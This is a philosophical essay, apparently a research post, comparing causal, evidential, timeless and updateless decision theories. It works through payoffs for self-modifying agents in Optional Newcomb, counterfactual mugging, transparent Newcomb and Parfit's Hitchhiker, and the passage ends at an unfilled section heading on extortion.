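In a case Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, an EDT agent will pay to avoid free evidence. This would be odd in most decisions, because Leonard Savage, I. J. Good and others proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. In Optional Newcomb, the agent faces the usual two boxes, and the experimenters will show it what is in the closed box unless it pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

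The EDT agent knows that if it sees inside the box, it will take both boxes, whether or not the million is there. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent expects to see an empty box. If it pays to stay ignorant, it will take one box and probably find the million there.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking inside the box. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that it would rather save the money and commit its later self to taking one box whatever it sees. An agent with perfect rewriting tools can make that commitment, and then it no longer minds looking.

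Everitt and colleagues programmed their agents to play a similar game and found that the CDT agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes either way. In another variant, the agents can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes. The CDT agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, while the EDT agent doesn't need the contract because it would take one box anyway.

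According to the philosopher Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, CDT agents may also turn down free evidence in some problems where they choose more than once.

Meacham discusses a betting case from Arntzenius in which learning hurts an EDT agent but not a CDT agent. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

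If the EDT agent hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, so it backs the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2, so it backs the Red Sox again. It expects to lose $7 overall. The CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7.

A bet on the Red Sox loses nine times out of ten, which is its main drawback. Once the EDT agent hears that it will win, it has ruled those losses out and stops counting them. Meacham notes that before the announcement, the agent would commit to betting on the Yankees. If it couldn't commit, it would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the announcement, the difference between an average gain of 70 cents and an average loss of 70 cents.

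Isaacs and Levinstein contrast these cases, in which the agent avoids information to protect a later choice, with one in which there is no later choice to protect. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and it is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round, and then he forgets the round. Rigging the light makes a red flash weaker evidence of tails. With EDT, John therefore thinks torture is less likely if he pays than if he doesn't, so he pays.

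Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that John is paying only for good news. They acknowledge that the calculation relies on a disputed view of how he should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. But an EDT John who could rewrite himself and had time to think before the first flash would bind himself not to pay. No policy about lights is evidence about how a fair coin landed, so at that point he would see the payment only as a cost.

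### What an EDT agent turns itself into

An EDT agent at time t does not necessarily turn itself into updateless EDT with the prior it holds at t. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes a successor roughly like this, called Son-of-EDT, which chooses its commitments using everything it currently knows and should succeed in whatever Newcomb-like problems it anticipated. The essay also compares Son-of-EDT to the whole-policy version of EDT that Everitt and colleagues define, but the comparison is loose. Their agent keeps conditioning on what it sees and takes both boxes once it has looked inside, whereas a successor that bound itself before looking would take one.

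Finnveden argues that Son-of-EDT isn't updateless EDT. In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build either a successor that always defects or one that runs updateless EDT with her prior. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and that if both build updateless successors, the two will almost certainly make the same choice.

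An updateless machine would cooperate, because by Alice's prior, cooperating costs it $1 and brings a 50% chance of $10, for an expected gain of $4. But Alice doesn't think her choice of machine is evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine will do. Whatever she expects to receive from Bob's side, building a cooperator leaves her $1 worse off, so she builds the defector.

The formula for W_t shows how the two calculations differ. Alice conditions on adopting a policy at t, while the updateless machine conditions on its own later choice. These events can be evidence about different things, so an EDT agent treats an old scan as varying with its policy only to the extent that adopting the policy is evidence about that scan.

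Finnveden suspects that the result generalises. If so, an EDT agent wants its successor to help the agents whose choices were correlated with the parent's at the time of the rewrite, and to ignore any new correlations of its own. The successor should also look for evidence about which agents were correlated with the parent. But when it estimates their influence over the parent's choice, it must not condition on what the parent chose, because their apparent influence would then fall to zero. This gives an ordinary EDT agent another reason to avoid information, since learning something new could lead its later self to help agents that its current self isn't correlated with.

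Finnveden assumes throughout that nobody predicts or observes anybody else's choice. He thinks building the updateless machine would be much better if Alice and Bob could see which machine the other had built. His example therefore doesn't show that an EDT agent would build the wrong successor for Newcomb's problem.

A defender of updatelessness can reply that the example depends on treating the same behaviour differently according to how the agent arrives at it. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with what they call a fairness assumption, that only a policy's final behaviour matters to its value. They think any proof that agents won't modify themselves needs some such assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying unmodified. Under their assumption, committing now to cooperate later must be worth as much as cooperating later without the commitment. Finnveden's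 example violates this, because committing is worth −$1 to Alice and the later cooperation is worth +$4.

The strength of this reply depends on how far apart the two choices are. If Alice commits at 7:30 and would otherwise have made the same choice at 7:31, it is hard to see why the two choices would correlate with different things. But if a person programs a machine that will act a thousand years later with vastly more computing power, the person's choice probably correlates with other people's choices and the machine's with those of other powerful machines, so the fairness assumption is much less plausible.

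Assuming fairness, Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of three results about updateless decision theory (UDT). One concerns UDT 1.1, a version in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, and fairness makes the two equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, although it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later self for the agent to trust.

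In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately, still using its original prior, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. An agent with that problem might well want to modify itself to use UDT 1.1.

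Demski and colleagues therefore add an assumption that no such traps exist, and prove that UDT 1.0 then has no strict preference for rewriting itself either. Their third theorem comes closer to describing an agent that trusts a later self whose choices it can't foresee. It covers only rewrites that change a single response, and it requires the agent to judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it.

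All three theorems hold the prior fixed. They describe an agent that has always been updateless, and they don't show that an EDT agent has any reason to become updateless once it has learned the result of the draw.

They also apply whether the prior is good or bad. Suppose Alice is certain that the draw is fair and binds herself on 1 June to help after every win. If she in fact wins 95% of the time, she will lose an average of $4.50 a day for the rest of the month. This matters for when an agent should first get its tools. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* warns that an EDT agent with unrestricted tools might start rewriting itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing. If it waited, it would have better beliefs on which to base its commitments, but the informational cutoff would prevent it from committing on behalf of possibilities it had ruled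 out in the meantime.

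## Which cutoff stops an agent from paying in counterfactual mugging?

Either cutoff can stop the agent from paying, depending on when it gets the chance to rewrite itself. Counterfactual mugging helps distinguish the two cutoffs because it involves both a prediction and a piece of news, and the agent can get that chance before or after each.

An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Nesov (2009) posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* with a prize of $10,000 and with heads and tails swapped.

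| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 |
| Agent that would refuse on heads | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying only loses it $100. Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay by stipulating that the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't have signed a contract about it, and that it will never meet the predictor again. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

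### Rewriting before the agent knows the result

Suppose first that the agent can rewrite itself before the scan and before it learns anything about the coin. A CDT agent will then commit to paying, because installing the instruction to pay causes the predictor to forecast payment, which makes the rewrite worth $450. An EDT agent will also commit, because installing the instruction is strong evidence of that forecast and so is worth the same amount.

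A self-modifying agent can commit to paying in counterfactual mugging without having heard of the game, because a successor such as Son-of-CDT follows one general rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises some doubt about how far such a rule can reach. It objects that deferring to an earlier self makes sense only if that self could foresee every possible situation, and a real agent has to be able to think of new ones.

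The $450 figure also holds only if no other predictor offers the opposite deal. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a predictor that pays only agents who would have refused the mugger. Let r be the probability of meeting this predictor instead of the mugger, and suppose it pays $1,000. A policy of paying the mugger is then worth $450 × (1 − r), and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000 × r. Paying is better if r is below 9/29, or about 31%.

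Now move the rewrite to after the scan, with the agent still ignorant of the result. The coin may already have landed, which makes no difference as long as the agent hasn't seen it. Let p be the CDT agent's probability that the predictor has forecast payment. The two options are worth:

- installing the instruction to pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × p × $1,000 = $500p − $50
- leaving its procedure alone: ½ × p × $1,000 = $500p

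Committing costs $50 on average for every p, so the CDT agent declines, as it does after the scan in Newcomb's problem.

An EDT agent uses a different p for each option, because it treats its decision to commit as evidence that the predictor foresaw it. With a perfect predictor, p is 1 if it commits and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent again compares $450 with nothing. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* makes the same distinction between the successors. If the predictor later reveals that it made its forecast before the rewrite, Son-of-CDT refuses to pay, whereas Son-of-EDT can still conclude that it should pay.

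### Rewriting after the agent has seen heads

The agent can learn the result of the toss before the scan only if the schedule is slightly odd. Suppose the predictor tosses the coin at 10, the agent sees the coin at 11, and the predictor scans the agent at noon whichever way the coin landed, even though it doesn't need the scan on heads.

A rewrite at 11:30 would still change what the scan records. An agent that had seen tails would make it immediately, because a promise to pay on heads would then cost nothing and bring in $1,000. An agent that has seen heads, however, gives tails a probability of zero. It can still cause a favourable forecast but expects to gain nothing from it, so the rewrite is worth −$100 under both CDT and EDT, and an agent following either theory declines.

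If the agent gets only unclear evidence of how the coin landed, its motive to commit weakens gradually. The stakes are ten to one and the threshold is 10/11, both as in Alice and Bob's draw, so committing before the scan stays worthwhile until the probability of heads reaches 10/11.

The agent in Nesov's version is in an even worse position, because by the time it first hears of the game, the coin has landed and the agent knows the result. If the scan is over too, the CDT agent can't influence the forecast. The EDT agent can regard paying as evidence of a good forecast, but on heads a good forecast earns neither agent anything. Each values rewriting itself to pay at −$100 and declines. It may well rewrite itself to pay in future games with new coins, but only after keeping today's $100.

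The table below compares the four reasoners from Alice and Bob's draw. CDT faces both cutoffs, EDT faces only the informational cutoff, the causal agent that keeps its early odds faces only the causal cutoff, and the LDT agent with early odds faces neither. Each entry is how much better the agent thinks a policy of paying is than a policy of refusing.

| When the agent considers the policy | CDT | EDT | Causal agent with early odds | LDT agent with early odds |
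|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan, result unknown | +$450 | +$450 | +$450 | +$450 |
| After the scan, result unknown | −$50 | +$450 | −$50 | +$450 |
| Before the scan, heads known | −$100 | −$100 | +$450 | +$450 |
| After the scan, heads known | −$100 | −$100 | −$50 | +$450 |

When the scan is over but the coin's result is unknown, the agents that refuse to pay are exactly those subject to the causal cutoff. When the coin is known to have landed heads but the scan hasn't happened yet, the agents that refuse are exactly those subject to the informational cutoff. Once the scan is over and the agent knows the coin landed heads, either cutoff is enough to stop it from paying. Freeing it from only one cutoff therefore changes the loss it expects from paying (from $100 to $50 for the causal agent) but not its decision.

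MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort theories in a similar way, but one of their labels could mislead here. Their "updateless CDT" maximises

E[U | do(decision rule)]

with no observations to the right of the bar. The decision rule is the agent's policy, and in their diagrams the prediction depends on it. An agent that reasons this way is treating the forecast as an effect of its choice even when the scan is over, so it would value paying at +$450 in every row. It escapes both cutoffs, unlike the causal agent in the table, which has only moved its beliefs back. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that wants to act as it would have precommitted to act has to make two changes, choosing a rule instead of a single act and no longer conditioning on what it has observed.

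### How accurate the predictor has to be

No real predictor is perfect. Let q be the probability that the forecast matches what the agent would do on heads, and suppose that errors in each direction are equally likely. Before the scan, with the result unknown, the two policies are worth:

- paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × q × $1,000 = $500q − $50
- refusing: ½ × (1 − q) × $1,000 = $500 − $500q

The difference is $1,000q − $550, so both CDT and EDT agents commit when q is above 0.55. Someone who knew the agent moderately well might meet that threshold.

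After the scan, the EDT agent does the same calculation and has the same threshold, provided it treats its decision to commit as evidence about the forecast that is as reliable as the predictor. The CDT agent has no threshold, because its expected loss from committing is $50 whether the predictor is right 55% of the time or always.

For a payment c and a prize R, the threshold is

q > ½ + c / 2R

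With Nesov's stakes, the accuracy threshold drops to 0.505. The fair coin doesn't appear in the formula because it halves both the cost and the prize, which is why the same formula gives the 50.05% threshold for an EDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed a learning agent to play Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one. The ratio is the same as $100 to $1,000, and the best policy in their game also switches at an accuracy of 0.55. At that accuracy, every rate of one-boxing earns the same amount. The mugging works the same way because the value of the agent's policy changes linearly with its probability of paying. An agent therefore gains nothing by committing to pay only some of the time.

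The program that Aryal and colleagues wrote also learns in an unusual way. When an observation rules out a branch, the update adds the value of that branch to a running total, whereas ordinary conditioning would drop it. There is little evidence that this removes the informational cutoff, although it seems like it would. The rule reduces to ordinary conditioning when the agent has a single precise hypothesis, and the experiments cover bandit problems and Newcomb-like games, none of which requires an agent to give something up for a branch it has ruled out.

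### Should the agent pay once it knows the coin landed heads?

The arithmetic explains why CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. Whether they should refuse is disputed, and the case for refusing is stronger than it may look from the $450.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues from Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, an agent's earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence, and each should do what is best given its own evidence. DiGiovanni thinks it sensible for the earlier self to bind the later one if it can. But merely intending the later self to pay doesn't bind it, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

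DiGiovanni discusses other predictor problems, but his argument applies directly to counterfactual mugging. No earlier self committed the agent to paying before it saw heads, and paying now would make it $100 poorer and nobody richer. One could object that paying is the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni answers that this holds only from a standpoint that is still uncertain of the facts, which the agent no longer occupies. Insisting that it choose from that standpoint anyway assumes the conclusion.

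Defenders of paying reply that the policy was worth having, and that no one can have it without paying when the time comes. One commenter on Nesov's post makes this argument using the other outcome, in which the predictor apologises and explains that it would have handed over $10,000, but it simulated asking for the $100 and got a refusal. The commenter argues that anyone in that position would wish they had been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter objects that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed and this agent has lost.

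The reply is right that an agent can't be a payer and keep the $100. But DiGiovanni could accept that and ask why an agent that has seen heads should still want to be a payer. If the standard is the average over both results, paying wins by $450, and if it is what the agent can expect given everything it knows, refusing wins by $100. The calculations can't say which standard to use, since each begins by adopting one. (Some writers hold that an agent should simply act as though it had committed earlier, which would settle the matter without a rewrite.)

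A symmetrical version of the game guarantees a profit to agents that consistently pay, but it supports paying in the original game less than that profit suggests. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on the other result. Consistent payers finish $900 ahead on either result, and consistent refusers finish with nothing. Unlike in the original game, the prize arrives in the branch the agent is actually in. An EDT agent that has seen heads can take its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on tails too, so it has a reason to pay without ignoring anything it knows, and only the causal cutoff is left to explain a refusal.

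*Embedded Agency* gives a better argument for taking the original seriously, using a card game it presents as equivalent. A player draws a high or low card and may show it or hide it. Suppose she then loses $100 × p², where p is the probability her opponent assigns to the card being high. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs $25 if her opponent still thinks high and low are equally likely. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $100 whenever she draws a high one. Hiding every card costs her an average of $25 a game, while showing the low ones costs $50. When she holds a low card, she is in the same position as the agent that has seen heads, because giving up $25 by hiding it would help her only if she had drawn a high card. The problem arises without anyone announcing a prediction, as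 long as the opponent understands how she thinks.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an awkward consequence of paying. Suppose an agent pays the mugger, who returns a week later with the same request, based on the same coin toss. The second deal is as good as the first by the odds the agent held before the toss, so it pays again. After a year of weekly visits, it would have paid $5,200 because of a possibility it had known to be false since the first week. An EDT agent that became able to rewrite itself only after the first visit would refuse all the later requests, even those for which the predictor had not yet scanned it, but it would commit to paying if each visit used a new coin toss.

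A CDT agent can have a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation, and the same reasoning applies here. An agent that hears the request can't be sure whether it is the real agent on heads or a simulated one on tails. If it gives each a probability of one half and cares about what the real agent receives, paying has an expected value of $450 even under CDT. This uncertainty removes both the informational and the causal cutoff, because tails is still possible and the agent's answer may cause the forecast.

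*Disentangling four motivations* points out that this subtly breaks the rules, because the predictor is supposed to be honest but would be telling a simulated agent that the coin had landed heads when it hadn't. The predictor could also simulate an agent that reasons identically but wants staplers where the real one wants paperclips. It would still learn how the algorithm responds, but neither agent would have a reason to make money for the other, which is mainly a problem for CDT. The essay also considers an agent that believes the tails world exists and cares what happens there. An EDT agent like this can have a reason to pay even if it had no chance to commit beforehand, though an orthodox CDT agent still has none. This motive is much harder to make sense of when the coin is a mathematical fact, because the other world is then impossible.

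## Which cutoff stops an agent from taking one box when both boxes are transparent?

Once an agent has seen the money, either cutoff is enough to stop it from taking one box if it uses CDT, and the informational cutoff stops it if it uses EDT. But some agents use a different kind of counterfactual, so they can see a full box, believe what they see and still take only that box.

The problem goes back to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). In the version that Arbital and most later writers use, the small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The rule has to specify a full box because a predictor couldn't promise to fill the large box for exactly those agents who end up taking it alone. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million, but only the large one when it sees that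 box empty, would make any forecast wrong.

The predictor also has to be fallible. If it never erred, an agent that takes both boxes could never see a full one. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that only one choice would then be consistent with the problem, so comparing two choices means dropping part of the description. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy.

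### Before the scan, behind the curtain and after looking

The scan happens at 7, at 7:45 the predictor either fills the large box or leaves it empty, and a curtain hides both boxes until 8. The agent can install the instruction "take only the large box if it is full". If the large box is empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000.

At 6:30 the two options are worth:

- installing the instruction: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
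- leaving its procedure alone: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT and EDT agents both rewrite themselves to take only the large box when it is full. This costs slightly less than committing to one box in the original Newcomb's problem, because the agent still takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty. The rewrite is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than about 50.025% of the time, compared with 50.05% when the large box is opaque.

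Now move the rewrite to 7:50, when the contents are settled but the curtain is still closed. If p is the CDT agent's probability that the large box is full, the options are worth:

- installing the instruction: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)
- leaving its procedure alone: $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Committing loses an average of $1,000 × p, so a CDT agent declines. If it foresees that it will decline, it expects the predictor to have foreseen this too, so it puts p at 1% and turns down the rewrite to save an average of $10. Agents of the kind that commit at 7:50 end up $979,010 better off on average than those that decline. An EDT agent treats its decision to commit as evidence about the forecast, so it does the same calculation as at 6:30 and commits.

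At 8 the curtain opens. If the large box is full, both agents see that a policy of leaving the small box behind in that situation would cost them $1,000, so both decline to adopt it. If the large box is empty, the policy would neither cost nor gain them anything, because it applies only when the large box is full.

| When the agent considers the rewrite | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | +$979,010 | +$979,010 |
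| After the scan, curtain closed | −$1,000 × p | +$979,010 |
| After seeing a full box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| After seeing an empty box | $0 | $0 |

Counterfactual mugging allowed four timings because the coin toss doesn't depend on the scan, so the agent could see the result before or after being scanned. With transparent boxes there are only three. The predictor fills the box based on the scan, so an agent that can see what is in the box has already been scanned. In the ordinary case, therefore, the informational cutoff never applies without the causal one.

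A CDT agent therefore loses its motive to commit at 7, and seeing the box at 8 makes no further difference. An EDT agent keeps its motive until the curtain opens and it sees the box.

### News that arrives before the scan

A strange enough source of information could reverse this order. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events it is about, as when a time traveller reports what she saw. Suppose an oracle with this kind of knowledge tells the agent at 6 that the large box will be full. The scan is at 7, so a rewrite at 6:30 would still influence the scan.

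The informational cutoff alone stops an EDT agent from taking one box if the agent trusts the oracle completely. The agent expects $1,000,000 if it rewrites itself and $1,001,000 if it doesn't, so it doesn't rewrite itself.

However, this requires the agent to trust the oracle a great deal. If the agent leaves itself alone, that is evidence that the predictor won't fill the box, and therefore that the oracle is wrong. With an oracle that is wrong one time in a hundred, an EDT agent that left itself alone would think the box equally likely to be full or empty, and it would do much better to commit. It declines to commit only if the oracle errs less than about once in 99,000 reports. Gallow argues more generally that deliberating can defeat foreknowledge, and that an agent shouldn't take such knowledge for granted while it decides. An agent that can see the million dollars has less room for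 doubt, and will more easily believe that the predictor made a mistake.

The right choice for a CDT agent is harder to settle. In Gallow's closest case, a pauper must go into battle and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it, and an oracle has told him that he will survive. Gallow argues that the pauper can't justify keeping his money on the grounds that he will live anyway, because he knows that he will survive but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. If he is in fact going to buy the armour, he would probably die without it.

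So on Gallow's version of CDT, the pauper recalculates the effects of the option he doesn't take, even though the oracle has reported one of those effects. The same method works for the agent at 6:30. Let c be its probability that it will rewrite itself. If it does, it gets the million, and leaving itself alone would have been worth the usual $11,000. If it doesn't, it gets $1,001,000, and rewriting itself would have been worth the usual $990,010. The options come to:

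- rewriting: $1,000,000 × c + $990,010 × (1 − c)
- leaving its procedure alone: $11,000 × c + $1,001,000 × (1 − c)

Rewriting is better when c is above about 1.1%. The oracle's report raises c, because a full box is a sign that the agent will commit. An agent that had given itself one chance in a thousand of rewriting would raise this to about 9% on hearing the report, and would then rewrite itself. But an agent that was certain it wouldn't rewrite itself would conclude that the predictor was about to make a mistake, and would stay as it was. Gallow thinks it is a real fault in CDT that its recommendations can depend on what the agent expects to do, though he shows that the fault also appears in problems without foreknowledge.

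Some causal theorists would not recalculate. Gallow discusses a rival theory from Reuben Stern that holds foreknowledge fixed while the agent supposes each act. By that rule the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and declines, as EDT does. Gallow objects that the rule gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds that fixed, taking the $1 looks just as good as taking the $100. The rule treats the outcome as settled even though the agent's choice produces it, which is a good reason to prefer Gallow's version.

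The informational cutoff therefore applies in fewer cases than it seemed to in counterfactual mugging. There, a CDT agent that learns the coin landed heads won't commit to paying, even before the scan, because rewriting itself can't affect the coin. With transparent boxes, an agent that learns before the scan that the box will be full can still commit to taking one box, because its rewrite helps determine whether the box is full.

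### How timeless decision theory handles a full box

Timeless decision theory (TDT), an early form of LDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, extends this recalculation to facts about the past. It uses a causal diagram with an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm. Arrows run from this node to the agent's act at 8 and to the predictor's forecast. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the node to that output, holds fixed everything that feeds into the node, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

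In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky specifies that this includes consequences the agent already knows. So a TDT agent that sees a full box accepts that it is full, but reasons that if its algorithm had output "take both", the predictor would have forecast this and the box would almost certainly have been empty. On this calculation, taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings an average of $11,000, so the agent takes one. It doesn't need to have committed beforehand or to pretend it hasn't looked.

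Yudkowsky defends the extra node with an example about calculators. A factory on Earth sets two calculators to work out 123 × 456, then ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone could inspect every part of both machines before they left and still not know what either would display. But on seeing 56,088 on the Venus calculator, they would know what the Mars one showed. Neither calculator influences the other, and the inspection has already accounted for their shared physical origin. Under the standard rules for causal diagrams, the remaining correlation needs another common cause, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the calculation itself. An agent that knows its own code but not yet its decision is in a similar position relative to a predictor that has read the code.

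The example is a good reason to include the node in a diagram of what the agent believes, but it doesn't show that the agent should choose by intervening on that node. A causal theorist could accept the diagram and intervene on the physical act at 8 instead, and would still take both boxes.

An agent using the same theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging if it updates on the coin. The predictor's forecast depends on the algorithm's output, but the coin doesn't. Whatever output the agent chooses, the coin still landed heads, and on heads the agent receives nothing even if the predictor forecast that it would pay. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky calls paying the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the one a self-modifying agent would want to be built to give, and admits that he has no general theory that gives it.

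| | On seeing a full box | On being asked to pay after heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Refuses |
| EDT | Takes both | Refuses |
| TDT, updating on what it sees | Takes only the large box | Refuses |
| Updateless LDT | Takes only the large box | Pays |

EDT and updating TDT both let an old forecast vary with the agent's choice, and they behave alike in counterfactual mugging. They differ when both boxes are transparent. EDT treats the choice as evidence to add to what the agent has already seen, so taking both boxes only shows that the predictor erred, whereas TDT can recalculate what the agent has seen.

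How much the informational cutoff restricts an agent therefore depends on what the agent's counterfactual holds fixed. EDT holds fixed everything the agent has learned for certain, whichever option it considers. Under Gallow's CDT, the agent can recalculate known effects of its own act, which matters only when it has foreknowledge. Under TDT, it can recalculate anything that depends on its algorithm, including the contents of a box that someone filled before it looked. Facts such as how the coin landed stay fixed under all three theories. To give weight to other outcomes of the coin, an agent has to use the beliefs it held before it learned the result, so changing the counterfactual can't replace being updateless.

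Drescher's original rule, as Yudkowsky reports it, reintroduces some of the coin problem. In the book, the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone whether it looks full or empty, and it errs 1% of the time. If errors are equally likely in each direction, an agent that always takes only the large box averages $990,000, while one that does so only when the box is full averages $10,990. The better policy therefore requires the agent to leave $1,000 beside a visibly empty box. An agent that is certain it always takes only the large box can infer from seeing it empty that the predictor has erred. Like the agent that has seen heads, it would give up money for the sake of an outcome that bad luck has already ruled out.

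### The hitchhiker in town

Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure, but without an alien giving away money. The agent values its life at $1,000,000, and the fare is $1,000. If the agent gets a lift, it ends up with $999,000 in value if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. If the driver leaves it in the desert, it has nothing. Each figure is exactly $1,000 lower than the corresponding payoff with the boxes, so the comparisons between policies are the same.

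The driver's look at the hitchhiker's face plays the role of the scan. Before the look, CDT and EDT agents would both rewrite themselves to pay. If the agent gets its self-modification tools after the look, while the driver is still thinking it over, a CDT agent treats the driver's judgement as fixed. It declines to commit because it expects that committing would lose it $1,000 times its chance of being in the truck an hour later. An EDT agent still commits at this stage. Once in town, neither agent would see any point in paying if it hadn't already committed.

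A TDT agent pays in town. According to Arbital, it needs to consider only what its algorithm outputs when it finds itself in town, because that output is what the driver predicted. If the algorithm had output a refusal, the driver would have left the agent behind. Yudkowsky adds in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent would pay even if the driver had made the prediction without the agent's knowledge, provided the driver could show that the prediction was reasonably accurate.

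This case is more realistic than the boxes, partly because the driver has an ordinary motive, getting paid. It's also easier for a CDT agent, because a driver who asks for a promise before deciding gives notice of the scan, and an agent that can rewrite itself then has time to do so. Arbital imagines a causal theorist who goes further and says that an ideal CDT agent would simply control its face. It replies that an agent without perfect control will let its expectations show, so what it would do in town affects what the driver sees now. An agent that can't fake an expression but can rewrite itself therefore has a good causal reason to install the policy of paying, as long as the driver hasn't yet looked.

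### The money in plain view

Two-boxers have an unusually simple argument when both boxes are transparent. The agent can see $1,001,000, and none of it will disappear if the agent also takes the small box. In the original problem, causal theorists have to ask people to imagine a friend who can see inside the boxes. Gallow recommends considering a choice from this better-informed standpoint whenever someone might confuse control over their beliefs with control over the world, and in the transparent case the agent already occupies it. EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing here, so it can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of causal reasoning.

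The reply also objects to TDT's counterfactual, on the grounds that a hitchhiker who refused to pay would still be standing in town and wouldn't vanish back into the desert. Arbital answers that nobody can look at a counterfactual world and check. On its view, a counterfactual is a rule for imagining, and insisting on the causal rule assumes what the two sides are arguing about. Arbital also argues that a CDT agent can badly misjudge the value of even the act it performs. If two thirds of people take one box in the original problem, the agent might value taking both at ⅔ × $1,000,000 + $1,000, then take both and get $1,000.

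That criticism has some force when the large box is opaque, but it doesn't apply to transparent boxes. A CDT agent can then see whether the large box is full, so it correctly predicts how much it will get by taking both boxes, which is $1,001,000 if the large box is full and $1,000 if it is empty.

Another difficulty is that LDT has no general procedure for its counterfactuals. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz asks why the agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood about its algorithm's output. He suggests that it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, which is an ordinary possibility. But this suggestion doesn't settle whether an agent who sees a full box should imagine an empty box or a mistaken predictor.

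One-boxers can still point out that agents who would take both boxes nearly always find the large one empty. David Lewis replies in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose. With transparent boxes, they can see that it isn't there. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, note that a two-boxer can in turn ask the one-boxer, who has just left $1,000 behind, "why ain't you richer?" They think missing out in this way can make either side look absurd without making it irrational, and they defend two-boxing even for agents with foreknowledge.

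Arbital quotes the philosopher James Joyce on a two-boxer called Rachel, who admits she wishes she were the type to refuse the $1,000. Joyce says she is wishing for the options that type of person gets, not endorsing their choice. Arbital replies that Rachel is powerless over her type only because she believes she is. Even a causal theorist can agree that an agent able to rewrite itself at 6:30 controls its type. At 8, the agent controls its type only under the counterfactual that the two sides dispute.

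## Which cutoff leaves an agent open to extortion?

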